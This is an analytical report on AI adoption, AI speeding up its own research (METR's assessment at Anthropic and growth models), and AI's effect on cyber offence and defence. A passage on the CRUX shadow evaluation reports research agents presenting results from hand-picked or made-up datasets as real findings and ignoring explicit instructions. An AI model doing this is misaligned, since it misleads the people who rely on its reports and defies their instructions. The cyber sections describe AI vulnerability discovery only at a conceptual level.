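AI use seems to be growing much faster than the number of users. Google's traffic from other companies' software would almost quadruple in a year if it kept growing at 40% every three months. Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, although only about a fifth of American firms used AI. The comparison is rough because both companies sell worldwide. Newer models and agents also use more tokens for each task, so four times the traffic may mean much less than four times the useful work. But the gap is large enough to show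 that slow growth in the number of firms using AI doesn't keep total use low.

### Output and jobs

Adoption surveys can't show whether AI has changed how much firms produce or how many people they employ. The Bureau of Economic Analysis paper found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries. So a survey in which firms say they want AI to save labour is an unreliable basis for predicting job losses.

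Effects this early would be hard to see in any case. Suppose a third of employees work at firms that use AI, and AI raises output per worker at those firms by 3%. Output per worker in the whole economy would rise by 1%, which ordinary ups and downs could easily hide. Similarly, a few firms could cut many jobs without much change in their industry's total. A small effect in the overall figures might mean that AI has not yet helped the firms that use it much, or that few firms have adopted it. If the reason is low adoption, the disruption may still be coming.

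### Which risks slow adoption reduces

Slow adoption gives people time to adjust and to notice mistakes. Suppose a hundred insurers want to use the same AI system to decide claims, and the system wrongly rejects claims from people with a rare illness. If all of them switch in one month, thousands of people are denied payment before anyone sees the pattern. If they switch over several years, the first few discover the fault and the others can avoid it. Slower adoption also lets insurers reduce their staff partly by not replacing people who retire.

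Slow adoption offers less protection than you would expect from a figure of 21%. Adoption is highest in large firms and in industries that depend on expert knowledge, so a faulty model could affect many employees and customers even if most firms never used it. Firms that avoid AI also rely on suppliers that use it. A small clinic could answer no to the Census question and still keep its patient records in software that an AI agent wrote.

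Slow adoption elsewhere does not stop a laboratory from using its own models, or a criminal from misusing one. Reluctant customers could restrain a laboratory by limiting its revenue, but the past year's sales show that a laboratory can grow very quickly without most firms as customers.

Caution may even make misuse more harmful if hospitals and power companies take years to adopt new defences while attackers start using AI immediately.

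The evidence that saturation slows AI is *weak*. OpenAI's revenue was flat for two months, but the leading developers' combined revenue was still growing when they last reported it, and planned investment is increasing. The grade would rise to *partial* if that combined revenue stopped growing for several quarters and the large cloud companies cut their spending as a result.

The evidence that slow adoption holds AI back is *partial*. Official surveys show that businesses are adopting AI far more slowly than it is improving, which delays job losses and limits careless deployment. But existing customers are using much more of it, and nobody has measured how much harm the delay has prevented.

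## Can AI research speed itself up without limit?

AI laboratories are much less cautious about using AI than most businesses. They use their newest models immediately, often to help build the next ones. This creates a loop in which better models do more of the research that leads to better models. By late 2026, the loop had probably helped one developer, Anthropic, progress about twice as fast as before.

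Using AI to build better AI can speed up progress once without making it accelerate forever. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, the easy ideas run out, and AI still shows poor judgment on research that has no clear target. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI improves quickly enough to make up for these limits.

### How much of the research AI does

Claude, Anthropic's model, writes more than 80% of the code that the company merges into its systems, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic also tests how much each new model can speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. On the company's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026.

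Writing more code doesn't speed up research by the same amount. In the second quarter of 2026, each engineer merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that eight times as much code still implies that coding agents more than double a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this calculation, which assumes that the code is as good and as concise as before.

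People's estimates of how much AI helps them depend on what they are asked. In an AI usage survey by METR (2026), respondents typically reported working three times as fast with AI, but said the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Someone who makes ten charts in the time that one used to take is ten times as fast, but the nine extra charts may be worth little. METR has tentative reasons to think that even the lower figures are too high.

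METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used a controlled test instead of relying on people's impressions. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an existing model further training. METR randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with the older Opus 4.6, so they were 1.8 times as fast. The gain over working without AI could be larger, since the pilot compared two AI models. But it covered only one task, which had a measurable goal, and AI does best at that kind of work.

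Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes measuring this driver directly by tracking the share of the company's AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee the agents doing it, and how the company divides its computing power. The analyst Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal figures that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the work AI already does.

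### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence that the loop affects overall progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) covers the figures in detail.

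METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the models' scores rose roughly as much in the year after October 2025 as they would have in two years at the old pace.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered when progress first sped up in late 2025, but METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, but researchers described "signs of life" that suggested to them it might soon.

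The estimate of the speed-up depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9× (95% confidence interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| The same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Scores of all developers' models | 1.4× |
| Values that would not surprise METR | About 1.3× to 3× |

METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison with them misleading.

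These figures come mostly from tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI likewise found that the industry's recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The benchmarks are also becoming saturated. The best models already get nearly everything right, which makes further progress harder to measure.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding, because METR could not publish the estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks it had seen. Anthropic redacted a majority of the information METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

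There are some reasons to trust it. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. It admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

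Anthropic's unpublished estimate was close to METR's. In its public risk report in August, the company said that AI had produced a significant speed-up, but less than a twofold one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version gave a central estimate only slightly under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

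The result was still higher than some well-informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI acceleration, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Someone looking only at released models could reasonably have missed the change, because those models' scores could also mean that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. The scores of unreleased models rule out that explanation.

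### When a loop accelerates

A doubling of speed doesn't show whether the speed will double again. A simple growth model makes clear what would have to be true:

growth rate of A ∝ R^λ × A^(−β)

R = L^α × K^(1−α)

The symbols have the following meanings.

- A is algorithmic efficiency.
- R is total research effort, which combines L and K.
- L is research labour, both human and AI.
- K is experiment compute.
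- α (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the importance of labour relative to compute. If α is 0.55, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 46%.
- λ (lambda) is how well extra effort turns into faster progress. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and algorithms become four times as efficient, the same effort produces progress at half the earlier rate.

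Now suppose that AI does all the research and K stays fixed. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L grows in proportion to A. Research effort then grows as A^α, and substituting this into the first line gives:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(αλ − β)

Progress speeds up only if αλ is greater than β. Otherwise each improvement makes the next one harder to find by at least as much as it helps the researchers. The table uses α = 0.55 and λ = 1.

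| β | αλ − β | Growth rate once A has risen tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.8 times the starting rate |
| 0.55 | 0 | Same as the starting rate |
| 0.80 | −0.25 | 0.56 times the starting rate |

Small differences in β lead to very different futures. If efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year and β is 0.30, the formula gives infinite efficiency in a little over two years. The formula leaves out any limit on how good algorithms can be, which would stop growth before then. With the same starting rate and β at 0.80, efficiency grows about 30-fold over three years, compared with 216-fold if the sixfold rate had continued.

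Experiment compute won't stay fixed. If it keeps growing and β is greater than αλ, progress settles at a steady pace that depends on how fast the supply of chips grows. With β at 0.80, algorithmic efficiency would eventually double 1.8 times for every doubling of experiment compute. Research would still go faster than it does with human labour alone, but it could not keep accelerating unless the chip supply grew faster too.

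Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) frames the same question in terms of how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. In the symbols above, this number is λ/β. If only labour mattered, progress would accelerate whenever the number exceeded one. If research also depends on experiments, with α at 0.55 and experiment compute fixed, the threshold rises to about 1.8.

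METR's finding isn't enough to tell which row of the table describes the real world, because adding a lot of AI labour to a human workforce speeds up research for a while whatever the value of β. If progress kept speeding up as the models improved, to three and then five times the old rate, that would suggest that αλ exceeds β. If it stayed at 1.9 times the old rate, the speed-up would be a single step.

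*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the findings as strong evidence that AI will take over AI research sooner than Davidson had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that. A modest rise in capability had brought a large rise in research labour, so L may grow faster than A, which would make acceleration easier than the model assumes. Even without continued acceleration, Davidson expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, and thinks society could not handle that.

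### How much faster researchers would have to be

If the overall pace of progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers' work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra's estimate starts with how much faster algorithms have to improve. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, so that effective compute (their product) grows 30-fold. At twice the speed, effective compute would grow 900-fold in a year, as much as it previously grew in two. If training compute still grows only fivefold, efficiency has to grow 180-fold, about 2.9 times the old rate on a logarithmic scale.

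Cotra estimates this number at about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. Cotra weights labour and experiment compute equally, so labour has to rise by the square of this number, or four to nine times.

The labour required rises further as new ideas get harder to find. If α and β are both 0.5 and λ is 1, doubling algorithmic progress from sixfold a year to 36-fold takes four times the normal labour at first. After six months, the algorithms are about 2.4 times better than they would have been and the next improvements are correspondingly harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes almost ten times the normal labour. After a year it takes 24 times. These values are only illustrative, but they show why Cotra's estimate of the present multiplier, about ten, is higher than the range of four to nine.

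A tenfold multiplier is a demanding claim. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, even a fourfold one would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI models and trading them for technical staff who could each do four hours of work every hour without tiring. The speed-up would have to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding. The post calls a fourfold gain very unlikely. Anthropic's staff informally told the company that they were getting about twelvefold help from internal models, which is close to Cotra's figure, but people can easily mistake faster coding for doing the whole job faster.

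### Did more computing power do some of the work?

Cotra assumes that experiment compute grew only at its usual pace, which Tadepalli thinks is unlikely. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more compute for research. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, but that does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, because training the final model and testing ideas are different uses of the same chips.

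Tadepalli uses exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. With these values, doubling algorithmic progress by adding labour alone would take about 3.5 times as much labour, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If research compute rises by the same factor as labour, each only has to double.

| Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, weights 0.55 and 0.45 | Labour needed if research compute rises equally |
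|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 4× | 3.5× | 2× |
| 2.5× | 6.3× | 5.3× | 2.5× |
| 3× | 9× | 7.4× | 3× |

In the last column, labour accounts for 55% of the increase in research effort and compute for 45%. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. AI's share is then 55% of that 80%, or about 44%, which is why Tadepalli puts it below half.

Anthropic's spending on compute fits this account, since it was higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the whole first half. However, some of that spending went to serving customers or reflected the high price of compute bought at short notice. High prices also weaken the argument, because a company that has to pay much more for extra compute will buy less than a simple model predicts. Separate figures for research compute before and after October 2025 would do much to settle the question.

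How much of the acceleration came from AI and how much from extra compute affects whether it can continue, even though Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the compute if AI had not produced more ideas to test. A company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has trained one, but it has to buy chips from manufacturers that already can't meet demand. If nearly half of the acceleration came from extra compute, a developer can't repeat it every year without taking a growing share of the world's supply. Tadepalli also thinks the result strengthens the case for regulating research compute.

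The division of credit could also affect Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra, Anthropic meets it if capabilities improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI automation, rather than faster growth in compute, is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is less clearly met. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

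### Can labour replace experiments?

The formula with exponents is based on the optimistic assumption that enough labour can always make up for a lack of compute. With α at 0.5 and experiment compute fixed, ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the research effort, and a hundred times the labour gives ten times the effort.

Labour and compute might instead be strong complements, like drivers and lorries. Extra drivers help a little, because the lorries can run day and night, but soon there is nothing left for them to drive. One simple formula of this kind takes the harmonic mean of labour and compute:

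R = 2 / (1/L + 1/K)

If both start at one, ten times the labour gives only 1.8 times the research effort, and no amount of labour can more than double it. On this view, even if AI wrote a million good research proposals, the need to run experiments would still limit progress.

Davidson argues that METR's findings rule out the strongest views of this kind, which some economists have endorsed. Labour grew faster, compute growth did not speed up, and progress doubled anyway. Compute could still become a bottleneck later, which Davidson always considered more plausible.

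But this argument holds only if research compute stayed on its previous trend, which Tadepalli doubts. If Anthropic expanded its research compute along with its AI labour, it has not tested how far AI labour can advance research without more experiments. Both disputes therefore depend on the same unpublished figures. METR's view that there will be no bottleneck in the coming year doesn't settle them, because a bottleneck would not appear while a company could still buy more compute.

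Older data are also inconclusive. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used figures from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how easily labour can replace research compute. Their basic model suggested that the two are substitutes, but a version that accounted for frontier experiments needing more compute as the best models grow suggested that they are complements. So the answer depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. If they can, a fixed stock of chips allows more and more tests as algorithms improve. But if they have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the final one, the number of useful tests stays small.

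### Are the ideas running out?

There is little direct evidence about β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, but Cotra's reasoning suggests that they do get harder to find. Before AI could help much, Anthropic and its competitors hired more researchers and bought more compute every year, and they needed that growth just to keep progress steady. If ideas had not become harder to find, the same growth should have sped progress up.

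Occasionally a new method makes progress easier. Davidson points out that some of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which gave researchers a new set of improvements to find. This raised progress without requiring more effort, but these improvements will gradually run out too. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, though the detailed evidence on bottlenecks is redacted.

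To find such a method, however, an AI agent must choose a direction before anyone knows how to score it, whereas an agent improving an existing training program already has a score to raise. Whether AI can keep research from running out of ideas therefore depends partly on its judgment.

### Work without a score

AI's ability to do research depends heavily on whether a computer can check the result. For their November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to METR's collection. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but that models remained weaker at work that requires judgment than at coding.

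In one such task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people in another task, scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is a normal part of AI research, so the first failure is directly relevant to whether AI research can speed itself up.

The most detailed test of AI agents on whole research projects comes from CRUX, which Kapoor and Narayanan help to lead. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduced the "shadow evaluation", in which an AI agent is given the central question of a good research paper that is not yet public. The paper's human authors then review the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

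They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra credit for experiments, and full access to a computer and the web. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

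The agents' first ideas were sensible and closely resembled those of the human authors. But the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or made up, and presented the negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course again. They stopped with hours left and more than half of the money for the AI model unspent.

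More feedback didn't help the agents, which sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their conclusions instead of designing better experiments. They also ignored explicit instructions, such as the paper's length limit.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept these limits but consider the papers too poor for bias to explain the result. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and agent software led to nearly all the same failures.

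Some AI-written papers have passed blind peer review. One, which people helped to prepare, passed at the main conference of a leading language-processing association in 2025. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes, and reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees assess the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if they were reviewed again.

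The model's age is a more serious limitation. Opus 4.8 produced both papers, and when the study appeared in August 2026, Kirgis and colleagues were already planning to test more papers with other models, including Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5. METR's results from November make it less likely that the weakness has disappeared.

Weak judgment slows the loop partly by wasting experiments. If a good researcher picks a successful idea one time in five and an AI agent does so one time in twenty, the agent needs four times as much experiment compute for each success. A laboratory with plenty of compute can absorb this waste for a while, so weak judgment slows the loop much more when chips are scarce.

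It also keeps people involved, and the time they take limits the total gain. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, eight of them for engineering and two for deciding what to test and what the results mean. If AI did the engineering instantly, the project would still take two weeks, so research would be at most five times as fast. Reaching Cotra's tenfold multiplier would also require AI to halve the time spent on decisions.

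Anthropic's internal models may already help that much with decisions, since they are ahead of the public models in these tests. Or the multiplier may be lower than ten because extra research compute produced some of the progress. The tests of judgment make the lower figure somewhat more likely, as does METR's finding that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the core of model training.

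People can work around AI's weak judgment by choosing the questions themselves and leaving the engineering to AI. Anthropic's researchers already do this, and progress there has doubled without AI that can run a project by itself. Weak judgment therefore does not prevent acceleration, but it limits how much labour a laboratory can add by running more copies of a model.

The evidence that limited compute for experiments slows the loop is *weak*. The claim rests on formulas whose exponents nobody has measured well, and METR did not foresee a bottleneck in the coming year. If the formulas are right, though, limited compute already offsets most of what researchers gain from AI. The grade would rise to *partial* if a developer's AI labour kept growing, its research compute did not, and its progress then slowed.

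The evidence that the loop slows as new ideas get harder to find is also weak. Hiring in the years before AI could help suggests the effect exists, but no published figure shows how large it is now, and reinforcement learning has recently made new ideas easier to find.

The evidence for weak judgment is *partial*. METR and CRUX observed weak judgment directly in work that AI research requires, and people still make the most important decisions because of it. But it has not prevented progress from doubling at Anthropic, and it may be temporary. The grade would fall if newer agents began to produce papers that the original researchers would accept.

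## Does AI help defenders as much as it helps cyberattackers?

Weak judgment holds AI back less in hacking than in research, because a computer can quickly check whether an attack works. AI is therefore making software flaws easier to find and exploit. Defenders can offset this by using the same tools to find the flaws first. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it and users install the repair, so AI helps organisations that update their software quickly much more than those that don't.

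### What AI changes for each side

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the developers didn't intend, such as read other people's files. An attacker also needs an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw to gain access. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits used to take skilled people a lot of time, so many targets weren't worth attacking.

Suppose an attack on a small dental practice would cost $10,000 in expert labour and earn $2,000, so nobody bothers. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the practice becomes a target even though its defences haven't changed.

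AI can now do much of the work of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that its model Mythos Preview could do both on its own. Dawn Song, a vice president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that two sets of tests, CyberGym and ExploitGym, show AI agents doing the same with real-world software. Agents have also been involved in real attacks, including ones on the AI companies Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to the OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026).

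Defenders have some advantages with the same tools. A company can run an AI model on its own source code, while an outsider often has only the finished program. The company can also look for flaws before it releases the software, and one repair can protect every customer. Deeper access helped defenders benefit from earlier generations of automated bug-finding tools. Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that the offence-defence balance determines how dangerous misuse is, cite this access in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The access advantage is smaller for open-source software, whose code anyone can read.

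Attackers also have an advantage because they may need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. Defenders must also repair flaws without breaking the software for the people who depend on it, a constraint attackers don't face. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that defensive tools can shift the balance unpredictably, because a tool that detects vulnerabilities may also help people exploit them.

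### How the balance shifts as both sides invest more

If attackers and defenders both search harder, it isn't obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied this with a simple model of *zero days*, which are vulnerabilities that an attacker knows about and the defender does not:

expected zero days = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

N is the number of vulnerabilities in the defender's software. A and D are the attacker's and the defender's efforts, measured in units that each yield one vulnerability on average. The attacker finds A vulnerabilities, and the rest of the formula is the chance that the defender missed any particular one.

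If an attacker and a defender each find 10 of a program's 100 vulnerabilities at random, they will mostly find different ones, and the attacker ends up with about nine zero days. If each side finds 50, the attacker has about 25. But if each finds 90, the attacker has about nine again, and if both find all 100, there are none left. More effort on both sides therefore helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*, and found the same pattern in a model of ground invasions, where a defender with few troops leaves gaps along the border.

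Better AI tools act like extra effort for both sides, so in this model they eventually favour the defender, but most of the benefit comes late. If the defender has found 90 of the 100 vulnerabilities, an attacker who finds only 10 can still expect one of them to be a zero day. If the defender has found 99, the attacker has to search the whole program to expect one.

The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If they use similar AI models, they will probably find many of the same vulnerabilities, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that this overlap would favour the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new vulnerabilities in the meantime, but programmers change software constantly. OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026) reports that AI coding tools are increasing "security debt", the security work that developers have put off. Garfinkel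 and Dafoe think defence would win decisively if defenders could find most of their vulnerabilities faster than new ones appeared.

A third assumption matters even more for AI. In the model, a vulnerability stops being useful to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it. Real defenders also have to repair it on every computer that runs the software. Suppose they do so for only a share r of the vulnerabilities they find. As long as neither side has found everything, the number the attacker can use becomes:

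usable vulnerabilities = A × (1 − r × D/N)

The table shows the result for a program with 100 vulnerabilities when both sides make the same effort.

| Found by each side | Defender repairs all it finds | Defender repairs 80% | Defender repairs half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19 | 20 | 22 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 75 | 19 | 30 | 47 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

In the last column, the attacker's position keeps improving. With equal effort, the number of usable vulnerabilities peaks when each side has found N/(2r) of them. If r is one half or less, the peak doesn't come before both sides have found every vulnerability, so better search tools help the attacker however good they get. Whether AI favours defence therefore depends on what happens after a defender finds a flaw.

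### From finding a flaw to installing the fix

The best public numbers on AI bug-finding come from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026. Through the project, Anthropic gives companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find vulnerabilities in important software. Anthropic also reports some findings directly to open-source projects and keeps a public record of those findings.

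That record suggests that fixing flaws is now harder than finding them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings by early November. Anthropic had made 7,349 of them public and marked only 217 as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes, about 800 findings per fix.

Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's figures and concluded that some of the criticism is justified, while some depends on an interpretation the figures don't support. The public record covers only part of the project, because partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair their own software without reporting anything to it. Their repairs might well outnumber the 217, and these companies have the staff to make them quickly. The public figures are therefore better evidence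 about volunteer-run projects than about large software companies.

Developers have to spend time checking that a reported vulnerability is real before they can fix it. According to VulnCheck, the developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. Anthropic says 94.2% of its findings are correct, but VulnCheck questions how that figure treats duplicates and withdrawn reports. Both figures could be right, since curl is a single project and a report can describe a real bug that has no effect on security.

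Companies that run the AI tools can do some of that checking. In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). This makes the remaining work more manageable, but somebody still has to write each fix and make sure it doesn't break anything. AI can draft the fix, but the people responsible for the software usually want to review it before they send it to millions of users.

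A finished fix may also fail to reach users. Developers normally fix the version they are working on, then copy the fix into older versions that people still use. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses cases where developers skipped the copying, which Nisimi calls "backport gaps". Anyone can see the fix in the project's public code, but the version on users' computers is still vulnerable. These gaps used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find, which helps both developers close them and attackers exploit them.

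AI helps least with the last step, installation, because writing a fix in minutes doesn't make it any faster to install. A phone can update itself overnight, but a hospital may need its supplier's approval before it updates a scanner, and then has to take the scanner out of use for the update. Some old equipment can't accept updates at all.

Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the new version of a program with the old one to work out what the developer repaired. AI makes that comparison quicker, leaving users less time to install the fix before attackers can exploit the flaw. If a software company installs a fix 3 days after its release and a hospital takes 60, each is exposed from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day it installs the fix.

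| | Exploit ready | Company exposed for | Hospital exposed for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers without AI | Day 30 | 0 days | 30 days |
| Attackers with AI | Day 2 | 1 day | 58 days |
| Attackers with AI, both install twice as fast | Day 2 | 0 days | 28 days |

Faster exploits add one day of exposure for the company and 28 for the hospital. If both halved their installation time, the company would be safe again, but the hospital would still be exposed for about as long as it was before exploits sped up. To eliminate its exposure, the hospital would have to install fixes within two days.

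The hospital's 60 days are realistic. In May 2017, the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed about two months earlier. Finding the flaw sooner would not have helped hospitals that hadn't installed the available fix.

Restricted early access gives defenders a lead of perhaps a few months before freely available models catch up. That may be long enough to fix a web browser that updates itself, but it is probably too short to fix a power company's control equipment. Even among the open-source vulnerabilities found in Glasswing's first seven months, most had no publicly recorded fix.

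So far, attackers don't seem to have made much use of the flaws Anthropic found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total. It knew of only two that anyone had exploited in real attacks. Defenders may have fixed the others in time, or attackers may have had easier ways to break in.

### Proving that a flaw is absent

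Defenders could avoid much of this race if their software had fewer flaws to begin with. Ordinary testing can't rule out flaws, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. *Formal verification* proves mathematically that a program behaves correctly for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so people don't have to trust the person or AI model that wrote it.

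Formal verification is an old method, but it used to take too much work for most software. Proving the security of seL4, the small core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Some libraries couldn't be proved safe until someone fixed a bug in them.

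The project started from the library's existing tests for a *fuzzer*, a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of partly random inputs to see whether any crash it. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of the library. Instead of trying more inputs, Claude proved that no input below a certain size would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The proofs apply to compiled code, the form that a computer runs, so they would also catch an error introduced during compilation.

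EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 entry points, inputs under 64 megabytes, and a simplified model of Linux running on a RISC-V chip, a type that few personal computers use. A program that calls the library in a different way may fall outside the proof. The proofs also don't rule out logic errors that don't cause a crash, such as a website letting anyone reset another person's password.

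In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, proving that a piece of code has no flaws of one kind takes the defender straight to the end of the search for them, without having to find them one by one and wonder whether any remain. Proofs are the best evidence that AI could give defence a lasting advantage, because even an attacker with a better model can't find a flaw that isn't there. But users still have to install the proven version, and almost all software has no such proof.

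### Replacing weak cryptography

In late 2026, AI systems found weaknesses not in code but in the mathematics of cryptography, which keeps data secret and lets computers confirm each other's identity. If a widely used cryptographic method is weak, repairing one company's software isn't enough, because the computers at both ends of a connection have to switch to a new method. The discoveries therefore test how well defenders can handle flaws that take a long time to fix.

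In July 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found attacks on a simplified version of AES, a standard way of encrypting data, and on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Neither result affected systems in use. Experts had been able to examine HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of review. The newsletter qtonicquantum reports that HAWK was withdrawn 17 hours after the announcement, though its designers had known about the attack since June. It could be dropped quickly because nobody depended on it yet.

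On 30 November, Anthropic published a new attack related to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand future quantum computers. The main American standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures, rely on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attack shows that one way of scaling up such methods adds much less security than cryptographers had thought.

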